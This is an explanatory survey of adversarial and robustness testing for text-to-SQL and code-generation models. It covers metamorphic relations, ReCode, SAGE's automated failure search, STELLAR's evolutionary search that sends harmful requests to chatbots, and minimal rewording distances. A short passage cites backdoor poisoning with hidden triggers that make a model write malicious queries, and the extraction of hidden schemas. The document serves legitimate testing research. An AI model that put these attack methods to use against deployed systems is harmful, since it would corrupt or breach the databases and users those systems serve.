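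Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that violating a metamorphic relation proves a fault only if the relation holds for every correct system. The synonym rule doesn't always meet this condition. It allows "the number of" to become "the amount of", which can also refer to a sum. If the manager asks for "the amount of orders in 2025", a generator could reasonably add up the `amount` column. Ma and Wang knew of this ambiguity but kept the rule because people write this way.

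Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found the same problem on general language tasks. Only about 60% of the 937 violations they checked by hand were real faults.

### Changes to programming tasks

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a similar suite for code, built from HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. It includes over 30 transformations, many from existing software. Some add typos to the docstring (the description inside a function) or paraphrase it. Others rename the function, for example from `customers_in_2025` to `customersIn2025`.

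In the remaining tests, the model receives the first half of a solution and has to complete it. The transformations change either the syntax of that half (e.g. turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop) or its format (e.g. adding blank lines).

Five annotators compared the original and changed versions of 150 prompts. For 90% of the prompts, a majority thought the meaning was exactly the same. The changed prompts scored 0.75 to 0.80 for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the originals. The lower scores were mainly due to the typos.

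ReCode's main measure is a worst-case one. The researchers create $s$ random versions of each prompt per transformation, and a task counts as solved only if the model solves all of them. They call the measure Robust Pass. If the model writes one program for each version, it is

$$\mathrm{RP}_s@1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\prod_{j=1}^{s} c_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the model solves version $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure makes the product 0, so the formula gives the share of tasks that the model solves in every version. The main experiments use this form with $s = 5$. If the model writes several programs per version, the researchers group them into rounds of one program per version and apply the pass@k formula, counting a round as a success only if all its programs are right.

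To see how this differs from average accuracy, suppose two models are tested on ten tasks with five versions each, 50 prompts in all. Model A fails on one version each of six tasks. Model B fails on all five versions of one task and on one version of another.

| Model | Prompts solved | Average accuracy | Tasks solved in every version | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 of 50 | 88% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
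| B | 44 of 50 | 88% | 8 of 10 | 80% |

If all versions of a prompt are equally likely, someone who writes one prompt per task has the same chance of success with either model. But with model A, success on a given task depends much more on how the prompt is phrased.

The published scores use an even stricter condition, which requires a model to solve every version of a task under every transformation in a group. For docstrings, that means ten transformations with five versions each. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the original tasks and 12.8% under this condition. For syntax changes on MBPP, its score fell from 57.1% to 3.8%. These drops aren't comparable with the 21.5-point drop on Spider-Syn, where each question has only one new version.

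Worst-case measures also magnify the effect of faulty perturbations. If each perturbed version of a task had an independent 10% chance of changing the task's meaning, 41% of tasks would have at least one faulty version among five, and nearly all would have at least one among fifty. Real faults aren't independent, and many don't mislead a model, so the actual effect is smaller.

*NLPerturbator* (2024) tested six open-source code models on prompts with variations in wording that occur in practice. People had checked the prompts by hand.

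### Results on newer models

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy on Dr.Spider. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) tested three of them on all 17 sets. The best, XiYanSQL-QwenCoder, fell 8.8 points, from 87.1% to 78.3%, compared with 10.7 points for PICARD. Changes to the database still caused the largest losses. The newer system also uses a second model to check the queries, which may account for part of the improvement.

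However, its error rate rose by two thirds, from 12.9% to 21.7%, while PICARD's rose by less than half, from 23.4% to 34.1%. Models' performance on the original questions has improved faster than their robustness to changes.

Other tests show losses of a similar size. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes SQL2NL, which writes paraphrases from the gold query and the schema to keep the meaning fixed. LLaMA-70B lost about 10 points on these paraphrases, and smaller models lost relatively more. In *SPENCE* (2026), researchers ranked paraphrases of Spider questions by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. Every model lost more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen Spider's questions in training, but distant paraphrases may also be harder to understand or less accurate.

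Some recent models are far more stable than others. *SQLStructEval* (2026) reordered the schemas for 200 Spider questions. The query structure that each model produced most often changed for 128 questions with GPT-5-mini and for 13 with Gemini 3 Pro. These changes aren't necessarily errors, since two queries with different structures can both be right.

ReCode's figures come from models released in 2022 or earlier and are a poor guide to how today's code generators would score.

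### Strengths and limits

Fixed suites let researchers compare models because every model gets the same cases. PICARD and XiYanSQL-QwenCoder are years apart, and their drops are comparable only because the 17 sets stayed the same. Since the cases don't change, people can also review them once and remove faulty ones.

Sorting test cases by type helps developers see what to fix. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one of which also received stored values that matched words in the question. When they rewrote the values in the questions, the version that received stored values kept 46.1% of its correct answers, while the other kept 35.8%.

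But developers can also fit a system to a published suite. Gan and colleagues raised RAT-SQL's score on Spider-Syn from 48.2% to 62.6% by giving the model alternative names for tables and columns, but they took those names from Spider-Syn itself. Training the model on Spider-Syn's training questions instead raised the score to 59.9%. About 35% of the substitutions in the development questions also appear in the training questions, so some of this gain may come from learning particular synonyms. *SQLSpace* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers find a weakness and write a test set for it, then developers optimise models until the set is no longer difficult.

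A fixed suite also tests only for failures that its authors thought of. Ma and Wang's schema rules mostly avoid changing the columns that a query uses, so they were unlikely to reveal the large losses that Pi and colleagues found by renaming those columns.

Finally, a fixed suite can't add tests in response to a failure. If a generator confuses `order_date` with `payment_date`, the suite can't add a test to check whether it also confuses other date columns. The ReCode researchers left out attacks that use the model's responses because these take more computation and make it hard to keep the prompts natural. In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang and colleagues use such attacks on text-to-SQL, starting from the rules in Spider-Syn, ADVETA and Dr.Spider.

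## How does an automated search find requests that a query generator gets wrong?

In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang and colleagues present SAGE (Systematic Automated Guided Exploration), a program that searches for questions and schema descriptions on which a text-to-SQL model fails. SAGE uses other language models to write the tests. It works without access to the target model's internals because it only sends the model requests and runs the queries it returns. Averaged over three target models, SAGE found a failure for 77% of the BIRD questions and 58% of the Spider questions that the models had originally answered correctly.

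### The steps of the search

SAGE starts from questions that the target model already gets right. For Gemma-3-12B, a general-purpose model, these were 823 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and 843 of the 1,034 in Spider's. The other two targets were OmniSQL-32B, trained for text-to-SQL, and inf-rl-qwen-coder-32B, trained by reinforcement learning. Each question, with its hint, schema and gold query, is a *case*.

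SAGE uses the model Qwen3-32B in three roles, each with different instructions. The *rewriter* suggests what might go wrong and writes the perturbations, the *checker* rejects perturbations that change the right answer, and the *summariser* describes the failures. SAGE stores the descriptions in a *failure catalogue*, which Wang and colleagues call the "Vulnerability Codex". The catalogue starts with the failure types from Dr.Spider, Spider-Syn and ADVETA.

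A test goes through these steps:

1. **Hypothesis.** The rewriter proposes three hypotheses per case about what might make the target model fail. "Ambiguity in column selection" is one example from the paper. This step takes place only once, before the first round.
2. **Retrieval.** SAGE looks up the five catalogue entries closest in meaning to the hypothesis. To compare meanings, a second model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
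3. **Rewriting.** The rewriter changes one part of the input. This can be the question and its hint, the descriptions of columns that matter for the answer, or the descriptions of columns that don't.
4. **Check.** The checker decides whether the original answer is still right. If not, SAGE discards the rewrite.
5. **Test.** The target model writes a query for the new input, and SAGE runs it on the database. If the result differs from the gold result, SAGE has found a failure.
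6. **Summary.** The summariser turns the failure into a general description with a probable cause, leaving out the names of particular tables and columns.

Because the target model's first result matched the gold result, step 5 amounts to a metamorphic relation between the two versions. SAGE still needs the gold queries to select the cases, and the rewriter also receives them.

The instructions for rewriting a question conflict, because the rewriter must keep the answer the same while introducing "more contextual framing, ambiguity, or reasoning cues". A question that becomes ambiguous enough has a second reasonable answer, and the search relies on the checker to detect this. The checker agreed with human reviewers on 89.3% of a small sample.

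For schemas, the rewriter must change the information about three to five columns. It can rephrase what a column contains, describe the values differently or give other example values, but it must keep all table and column names. SAGE therefore can't test renamed columns, which caused the largest losses in ADVETA, or a different division of the data into tables. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports that models' answers differed substantially between logically equivalent schemas that held the same data.

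The published instructions don't fully match the procedure. Only the two versions for schemas have a place for catalogue entries, and none of the three has a place for the hypothesis. The version for irrelevant columns describes all the columns the rewriter will receive as relevant. These mismatches may be omissions or copying errors in the paper, but they make it unclear how much the catalogue influences the rewritten questions.

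### Two update equations

SAGE runs for up to three rounds. Wang and colleagues describe round $t$ with two functions:

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Phi_{\text{disc}}(D, \mathcal{V}_{t-1})$$

$$\mathcal{V}_t = \Phi_{\text{evol}}(\mathcal{V}_{t-1}, \mathcal{F}_t)$$

Here $D$ is the set of cases that the target model solved, $\mathcal{V}_{t-1}$ is the catalogue at the end of the previous round, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of failures found in this round. The first function, discovery, covers steps 1 to 5 and returns $\mathcal{F}_t$ from $D$ and $\mathcal{V}_{t-1}$. The second function, evolution, summarises those failures and adds them to the catalogue, which gives $\mathcal{V}_t$ for use in the next round.

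In simplified pseudocode, the whole search is:

```
catalogue = failure types from Dr.Spider, Spider-Syn and ADVETA
open = three hypotheses for each solved case

for round = 1 to 3, while open is not empty:
    new_entries = empty
    still_open = empty

    for each (case, hypothesis) in open:
        examples = the 5 catalogue entries closest to hypothesis
        if round = 1: parts = one part of the input
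        else:         parts = all three parts
        found = false

        for each part in parts, until found:
            variant = rewrite(case, hypothesis, part, examples)
            if the checker accepts variant:
                if result(target_model, variant) ≠ gold result:
                    add summary of the failure to new_entries
                    found = true

        if not found: add (case, hypothesis) to still_open

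    catalogue = merge_duplicates(catalogue + new_entries)
    open = still_open
```

The merging step combines two entries if the Euclidean distance between their embeddings is below 0.1. This is a strict condition. If the embeddings $a$ and $b$ have length 1, as is usual, their distance depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\lVert a-b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

A distance of 0.1 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.995, where 1 means the embeddings are identical. Two entries that describe the same failure in different words could easily be further apart than that, and both would stay in the catalogue, so the five entries that SAGE retrieves may include several versions of the same idea.

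### The search budget

In round one, SAGE makes three attempts per case, applying each of the case's three hypotheses to only one part of the input. It takes the hypotheses in numerical order, regardless of their content, and applies the first to the question and the other two to the two kinds of schema description. It may therefore first test a hypothesis about the wording of a date on the description of an unrelated column.

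From round two, SAGE tries every remaining hypothesis on all three parts. A case for which no hypothesis has worked gets up to nine attempts in round two and nine more in round three. With $K$ hypotheses per case, $P$ parts of the input and $T$ rounds, the maximum number of attempts is

$$B = K + (T-1)KP = 3 + 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 21$$

SAGE drops a hypothesis as soon as it produces a failure but keeps testing the case's other hypotheses. If one hypothesis produces a failure in round one and the other two never do, the case gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 attempts. Attempts after the first failure can add entries to the catalogue but can't raise the share of cases with a failure, because the case already counts.

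For Gemma-3 on BIRD, the search can make at most 823 × 21 = 17,283 attempts. Each attempt requires a rewrite and a check, and if the rewrite passes, the target model also has to write a query. This gets expensive with a commercial model. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, they ran only one round of three attempts per case and reused the catalogue from the search on Gemma-3.

### One round on the shop's orders

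The following example is invented. The manager asks how many customers ordered in 2025, and the target model correctly answers with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. The test database has the five rows from before, including the second order by customer 17, so the right answer is 3. The rewriter proposes three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Part rewritten | New version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses customers with orders | Question | "How many customer orders came in during 2025?" | The checker rejects it, because the right answer is now 4 |
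| The model assumes that IDs never repeat | Relevant description | `customer_id`: "Unique ID that the shop assigns to each customer" | The checker accepts it, and the model's query returns 4 |
| The model looks for the date in the wrong column | Irrelevant description | `amount`: "Value of the order on the day of purchase" | The checker accepts it, and the model's query returns 3 |

The table `orders` is too small for SAGE's rule that at least three columns must change, so the example changes one at a time.

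The old description of `customer_id` was "ID of the customer who placed the order". The new one is also true, since no two customers share an ID. But a customer's ID appears in the table once for every order, and the target model now writes a query that ignores this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

Without `DISTINCT`, the query counts customer 17 twice. The summariser receives the hypothesis, the new description and the model's output, and writes a catalogue entry:

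The model counts people more than once when their IDs repeat, probably because the schema describes the ID as unique. This means that each ID belongs to one person, but the model treats it as appearing in only one row of the table and leaves out `DISTINCT`.

The cause given for the missing `DISTINCT` is a guess, because the target model may have left it out by chance and SAGE doesn't rerun the model on the old description to check.

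In round two, SAGE drops the second hypothesis and tries the first and third on all three parts of the input. It looks up the closest catalogue entries again. For the first hypothesis, these may now include the new entry, since both are about counting customers. The new entry can also help with other databases. If a hospital's table of examinations has a `patient_id` column, the rewriter might describe that column as the patient's unique number and test whether the target model counts examinations instead of patients.

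### How earlier results guide later tests

SAGE adapts its search by using a catalogue of what has worked, unlike a program that rewrites questions at random, which would also find failures if it ran for long enough. SAGE retrieves the parts of the catalogue that suit the current hypothesis. It drops hypotheses that succeed and keeps testing the others, so later rounds concentrate on cases where the target model has not yet failed.

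However, this adaptation is limited because SAGE adds new entries to the catalogue only at the end of each round. In round one, the catalogue contains only failure types from the fixed suites, so a failure on the first case can't help with the second until round two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest updating the catalogue after every batch of cases.

SAGE also never revises a hypothesis, and it doesn't keep the rewrites that failed to cause an error. In round three the rewriter can produce nearly the same text as in round two, because the pseudocode doesn't include earlier attempts in its input. Only the catalogue entries and the randomness in the rewriter's output vary between rounds.

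According to the paper, the search stops when the catalogue stabilises or the rounds run out. But the pseudocode has no test for stability, and the search it describes stops only when no hypotheses are left or after round three.

It's hard to tell how much each component contributes, because Wang and colleagues didn't test retrieval, the checker or the summariser separately. They did vary the number of rounds and the parts of the input that SAGE could rewrite.

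### No measure of near misses

Most optimisation methods need a score that shows whether one candidate is better than another. In hill climbing, for example, a program makes a small change to a candidate, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. SAGE's score shows only whether a variant causes a failure, so all variants that don't cause one get the same score, even if some came much closer than others.

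Suppose the target model would wrongly count rows in 30 of 100 answers to one variant and in none of 100 answers to another. SAGE runs the model once on each variant, so it will probably get two correct answers and treat both variants as equally useless. Hill climbing with a graded score would keep the first variant and change it further.

The search could score each variant by having the target model answer it several times and measuring the share of wrong results. Ten answers per variant would raise the limit for each case from 21 queries to 210.

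A search could also measure how much the model's queries vary. *SQLStructEval* had models answer paraphrased Spider questions repeatedly and counted the different query structures. GPT-5-mini produced an average of 13.2 structures per question, and Gemini 3 Pro produced 1.5. A search could concentrate on wordings that produce many structures, on the assumption that the model is less stable there, but this would sometimes lead it to harmless variation.

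*SQLSpace* trains a classifier to predict from a question's features whether a given model will get it wrong. It measures how much each feature matters by shuffling that feature's values and checking how much worse the predictions become. When the classifier predicts a failure, GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove the features most responsible, which improved the accuracy of two small models on BIRD. An adversarial search could instead add those features and rank the variants by predicted risk before running the target model, though nobody seems to have tried this on text-to-SQL.

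SAGE also can't accumulate small changes until the target model fails, because it starts every rewrite from the original input and changes only one part. Suppose the shop's target model would fail only if the question were vague and the schema also called `customer_id` unique. SAGE would test each change separately and find no failure. So even if the model passes all 21 attempts on a case, it may still fail on a similar input.

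The yes-or-no score does have practical advantages. SAGE needs only the target model's ordinary output, so it works on commercial models that don't output the probabilities behind their answers. It also doesn't depend on a proxy such as the number of query structures, which might have little to do with errors.

### Other attacks on text-to-SQL

SAGE appears to be the only published adaptive search for wrong answers in text-to-SQL. Wang and colleagues found no directly comparable earlier method, so they built a baseline from the failure types in the fixed suites.

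The closest earlier work is *Utilising Large Language Models for Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-SQL* (Sahitaj, Nilles and colleagues, 2025). It used two language models, Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Mixtral with 47 billion, to rewrite Spider questions. It then tested the rewritten questions on three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 that differed only in how much extra training they had received on related tasks.

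The changes affected characters, words or whole sentences. In the shop manager's question, a one-character change might turn "customers" into "custmers", and a one-word change might replace it with "buyers". A sentence-level change might reword the whole question as "What was the number of customers with orders in 2025?"

Sahitaj and colleagues produced 77,292 adversarial examples from 2,147 questions, or exactly 36 per question, which suggests that they applied the same attacks to every question regardless of how the victim models answered. SAGE instead stops working on a hypothesis once it succeeds and uses the result in later rounds. The perpetrator method is therefore closer to a fixed test suite written by language models, although it can produce new wordings for any question.

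Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most, which fits the earlier results on Spider-Syn. Giving the models under attack the database schema improved their accuracy considerably, but extra training didn't always make them more robust.

Other recent work on robustness uses predefined types of change. *EvoSchema* (2026), for example, applies them to tables and columns to imitate how a company's schema develops over time.

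Some automated attacks on text-to-SQL models aim to breach security rather than find wrong answers. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, try to reconstruct a hidden schema from a model's responses. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (2025) describes how an attacker can poison the training data so that a hidden trigger in a question makes the model write a malicious query.

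*DexterSQL* (2026) builds a catalogue similar to SAGE's but does not search over requests. It runs a model on unchanged training questions, compares the results with those of the gold queries, and groups the explanations of similar failures. In one such failure, the query calculates a ratio by dividing two whole numbers, and some database software drops the decimals, so 3 divided by 4 gives 0. *DexterSQL* turns each group into a rule that contains a summary of the failure, the faulty SQL pattern, the correct pattern and an instruction for fixing it. SAGE's entries describe the failure and its probable cause but contain no correct pattern, because they are meant to help the rewriter cause the same failure elsewhere.

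## How is such a search run on code generators and other language-model applications?

SAGE can't distinguish a near miss from an easy pass, so it never builds on a change that almost worked. An older family of software testing methods, called *search-based testing*, does build on such changes. It treats finding failures as an optimisation problem, in which a program repeatedly alters test inputs to improve a score.

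### Search-based testing

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) defines such a test by the application under test, the set of possible inputs, a *fitness function* that scores each input, and an oracle that decides which scores count as failures. To make text searchable, it describes each request by a list of *features*, such as its tone or the number of filler words. The search changes the features, and a language model writes a request to match.

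Suppose that a tester wants wordings of the shop manager's question that make a generator count orders instead of customers. The tester picks three features and measures fitness as the number of wrong results in ten attempts:

| Variant | Tone | Date | Filler words | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | "in 2025" | None | 0 |
| B | Slang | "in 2025" | Two | 2 |
| C | Neutral | "in '25" | None | 3 |
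| D | Formal | "from January to December 2025" | One | 0 |

An *evolutionary algorithm* breeds new variants from the fittest ones:

1. **Selection.** The program draws two variants at random and keeps the fitter one as a parent. B and C will usually win.
2. **Recombination.** Two parents swap some of their features. If B and C swap dates, one child has slang, two filler words and "in '25".
3. **Mutation.** Now and then the program changes a feature at random, so that the search also tries values that neither parent had.
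4. **Evaluation.** A language model turns the child's features into a request, perhaps "Hey, um, so how many customers ordered in '25?", and the generator answers it ten times.
5. **Survival.** The program keeps the fittest variants, old or new, and starts again until the time runs out.

If the new child causes six wrong results, the search has built a frequent failure out of changes that rarely cause one alone.

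This only works if failing inputs have something in common. If they were scattered at random, fit parents would produce no better children than unfit ones, and the tester might as well pick inputs at random.

### The smallest rewording that causes a failure

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) measures how far the wording of a coding task can move from the original before the model writes a program that behaves differently. Its method, *scenario domain analysis*, automatically generates rewordings, sorts them by distance from the original, and tries them in that order until one fails. Earlier results affect only when the search stops and whether it generates more rewordings, so the method is simpler and less adaptive than SAGE.

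Let $t$ be the original description, $x$ a rewording and $d(x,t)$ the distance between them. The *minimal distance to failure* is the distance of the closest rewording on which the model $M$ fails:

$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\, d(x,t) : M \text{ fails on } x \,\}$$

A rewording is *safe* if the model doesn't fail on it or on any rewording closer to the original. The *maximal safe distance* is that of the furthest safe rewording:

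$$\nabla(t) = \max\{\, d(x,t) : x \text{ is safe} \,\}$$

As an invented example, take the task "Write a Java method that returns the number of customers who ordered in 2025". Suppose that only three rewordings exist:

| Rewording | Distance | Program |
|---|---|---|
| "... the count of customers who ordered in 2025" | 0.05 | Counts customers |
| "... the count of clients who ordered in 2025" | 0.12 | Counts customers |
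| "... the count of clients who bought in 2025" | 0.20 | Counts orders |

The maximal safe distance is 0.12 and the minimal distance to failure is 0.20. They differ because no rewording lies between them. In an image, a tester can change the brightness of a pixel by any small amount, so failures begin where the safe zone ends. Text changes by whole words, which leaves gaps between the possible distances. A fourth rewording at 0.26 would be outside the safe zone even if the model got it right, because a closer one had failed.

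Paul and colleagues average both distances over 900 Java tasks. They create the rewordings by replacing words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, without changing the sentence structure. If the search misses a close rewording that causes a failure, the measured distance to failure is too large.

The model fails if its new program and the one it wrote for the original description give different results on automatically generated tests. Under this definition, a correct new program counts as a failure if the original one was wrong. Elsewhere the paper describes comparing the new program with a reference solution, which would avoid this problem, so it is unclear which check the researchers used.

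Many of the rewordings are poor. For example, the neighbours of "character" include "protagonist", which gives "replace a specified protagonist while another character", and the nearest neighbours of "write" include "read". Paul and colleagues keep such cases, arguing that people also choose wrong words. But few programmers would make these mistakes, and a model that takes "protagonist" literally isn't obviously wrong.

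The four models they tested all date from 2023 or earlier. The table gives two of their ten measures, both taken at the first failure:

| Model | Similarity rated by a RoBERTa model (lower is more robust) | Euclidean distance (higher is more robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| Codex | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Falcon 7B | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The paper's significance tests don't support the confident best-to-worst ranking claimed in its abstract. On the RoBERTa measure, Gemini Pro does significantly better than the other three models and Codex does significantly better than Falcon, but Llama 2 doesn't differ significantly from Codex or Falcon. No other measure separates Gemini Pro from all three.

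The result for Codex and Llama 2 is also hard to reconcile with the averages. Their RoBERTa scores differ by 0.107, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so a test on the same 900 tasks should have shown a clear difference. If the averages are right, Gemini Pro and Codex tolerated larger changes than the other two models, and which of Llama 2 and Falcon ranks higher depends on the measure.

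On average, the first failure came after a change of two or three words. It came sooner on tasks with a higher *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly one plus the number of branches and loops in the reference solution. The correlation between complexity and the RoBERTa score was 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the model, though it seems to have been calculated from the averages for only six levels of complexity. Models were also less robust on topics such as multi-threading than on arrays and text.

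Some of this effect may be chance variation, which is probably greater on harder tasks. Like SAGE, the algorithm doesn't check for this by rerunning the model on the original description.

The search used 14 to 15 queries per task on average. By comparison, Paul and colleagues cite 148 to 286 queries per failing input for BASFuzz, a guided search on other language tasks. The model took about 18 seconds to write each program, and generating tests to check it took another 320 seconds.

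In 2023, Zhu and Zhang published an attack on GPT-2 that used the model's internal scores to decide how to alter the description of a Python task. It changed 1.8 words on average. The scores give the search graded feedback, which SAGE lacks, but using them requires access to the model's internals.

### An evolutionary search on conversational systems

Sorokin and colleagues, most of whom work at the carmaker BMW, built STELLAR to test conversational systems. None of its three applications generates code:

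- **SafeQA** sends harmful requests to a language model to see whether it gives an unsafe answer.
- **NaviQA-I** recommends restaurants and other places from a public dataset of US businesses.
- **NaviQA-II** is BMW's own in-car assistant, which looks up places online and also answers questions about the car.

STELLAR uses style features such as politeness and slang, content features such as the type of place and its minimum rating, and perturbations such as missing words, filler words and words that sound alike. The navigation features allow 11,664,000 combinations. Rules remove senseless combinations, such as a hospital with a preferred cuisine. STELLAR also discards requests too similar to earlier ones.

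For SafeQA, the fitness function is a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) that GPT-4o-mini assigns to each answer. The search aims to minimize this score. After the search, a yes-or-no judgement determines which answers count as failures.

The navigation systems have two fitness scores. GPT-4o-mini rates the wording of the reply on its relevance $R$, its directness $D$ and whether it offers a next step, $P$:

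$$f_1 = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P$$

The other score, $f_2$, measures how well the best recommended place matches the request. For each constraint $c$, it takes the distance $\mathrm{dist}_c$ between what the user asked for and what the system returned:

$$f_2 = \max_{\text{places}} \sum_c w_c\,(1 - \mathrm{dist}_c)$$

The type of place has a weight $w_c$ of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1. Sorokin and colleagues then normalise the weighted sum. If no suitable place exists and the system returns none, the score is 1. A test fails if either $f_1$ or $f_2$ is below 0.75.

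This threshold may be too lenient. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4, and the system returns a Chinese restaurant with that rating. The type of place and the rating match, which gives 3 out of a total weight of 4. If normalising means dividing by the total weight, $f_2$ is at least 0.75 and the recommendation passes. Yet the paper gives a Chinese restaurant in place of an Italian one as an example of a failure.

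The researchers compared STELLAR with random testing and with a method that covers combinations of four features at a time. On SafeQA, they also compared it with ASTRAL, a coverage-based tool that works through combinations of features without learning from the results. Each method had two hours per run on SafeQA and three on navigation, and they averaged the results over six runs.

STELLAR found more failures than every other method on every model, up to 4.3 times as many and 2.5 times as many on average. On SafeQA, the share of its tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the small model Mistral 7B. This share was on average 2.2 times that of the best competing method. On navigation, the share ranged from 24% to 39% and was on average 2.5 times as high. ASTRAL beat the random and combinatorial methods on only two of the six models tested on SafeQA, so covering more combinations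 helped little without feedback.

Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues clustered similar failures from all methods and counted how many clusters each method reached. On SafeQA, random testing reached more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models, for example 92% against 82% on Mistral 7B. STELLAR reached more on GPT-5-Chat, with 98% against 96%. An evolutionary search tends to return to regions where it has already found failures, and STELLAR's fitness function doesn't reward finding new kinds.

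The search found some new types of failure in BMW's assistant. A BMW testing expert reviewed nine types and said that earlier testing had missed two. In one, a slip in the request made the assistant misread the name of a place, as in "I could not find ae supermarket". In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a technical filter. Other types, such as a failed connection to the service, had little to do with language.

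The failure counts depend on GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether each output is a failure. Its F1 score was 0.79 on SafeQA and 0.71 on the wording of navigation replies, where 1 would mean it found every failure and raised no false alarms. The search looks for low scores whether or not they are correct, so some of the failures it collects may be the judge's mistakes.

### Searching for a good set of tests

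An evolutionary search can also choose which perturbations to use. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) searched for small groups of metamorphic relations that expose many failures at low cost. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on summarising texts and deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

The search started from 240 relations, each of which applied one type of perturbation, such as deleting characters or replacing words with synonyms. A combined relation applied up to four of these relations to the same text. Each candidate was a group of 3 to 30 single or combined relations. Recombination swapped parts of two groups, and mutation added, removed or replaced relations or changed how they were combined.

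A perturbation that turns a text into nonsense will change the model's answer without revealing a fault. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiply the share of texts on which the answer changes by the similarity between the original and perturbed texts. If a relation changes 68% of answers but has a similarity of only 0.11, it scores 0.07, while one that changes 33% with a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. Let $S$ be the average of these scores over a group and $C$ its cost in tokens, the units of text that models process, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The single-objective genetic algorithm minimises

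$$F = 0.5\,(1 - S) + 0.5\,C$$

The other three algorithms, NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D, treat failures and cost as separate objectives. They look for the *Pareto front*, the groups that no other group beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. A tester can then choose between a lower-cost group and a more thorough one.

All four algorithms achieved better fitness than random search on both tasks and both models. MOEA/D did best, and the single-objective algorithm was close behind. But MOEA/D took 12 to 18 hours per run on the positive-or-negative task, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the others. On summaries, it took nearly ten times as long as the others and covered the smallest part of the range between groups that take few resources to run and groups that test thoroughly.

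The comparison may favour the evolutionary algorithms. According to the pseudocode, random search replaces its best group whenever a new one exposes more failures, regardless of cost. The other algorithms also select for low cost, which counts towards the final fitness values.

Three perturbations appeared in the best groups for both tasks and both models: replacing letters with digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding a random word, and substituting synonyms. Combined relations made up only about a third of the groups the four algorithms chose, even though there are far more combinations than single relations. The search produces a fixed suite that a tester can run on another model without searching again.

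### Vague and incomplete coding tasks

A search over coding requests also needs to know which features are worth changing. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared three types of defect on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Like the authors of ReCode and NLPerturbator, they used predefined changes and not an adaptive search. GPT-5-mini rewrote tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, to produce 6,573 defective descriptions:

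| Defect | Original | Defective version |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "sort a given matrix in ascending order according to the sum of its rows" | "arrange a given matrix in ascending order according to the total of its rows" |
| Missing requirement | The same | "sort a given matrix according to the sum of its rows" |
| Typing or formatting error | The same | "... in ascdcending order ..." |

Missing requirements lowered pass@1 the most, by up to 15.3%. Vague wording had a moderate effect that varied between benchmarks, and formatting errors had little effect. The type of defect and the benchmark affected the results more than the model's capability did.

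However, removing a requirement can change the right answer. If the shop manager leaves out "in 2025" and asks how many customers have ordered, a generator that counts customers from all years is correct. The tests in this experiment still check for the original requirement, so the lower scores measure how often a model guesses what the user left out. This matters in practice, since people forget to mention things, but an adversarial search that deleted requirements would report many failures that aren't the generator's fault.

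LiveCodeBench was much less sensitive to the defects. One of its problems asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of distinct positive integers in which no pair adds up to a given number. The defective version says only "integers", so negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low and the problem has no answer. But the description still includes worked examples, so a model can infer the intended meaning.

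Even some of the original descriptions are defective. Akli and colleagues trained a small model, SpecValidator, to recognise defects and ran it on the unmodified benchmarks. People checked the descriptions it flagged and found that about 72% were defective.

Many of the resulting errors are silent, as with database queries. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested code generators on ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of HumanEval and MBPP tasks, and 60 to 90% of the code that compiled did the wrong thing.

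A defect in the prompt can also improve the generated code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that introducing such defects consistently improved results on LiveCodeBench. It tentatively suggests that some wordings lead a model to associate the task with the wrong concept, and that removing them prevents this.

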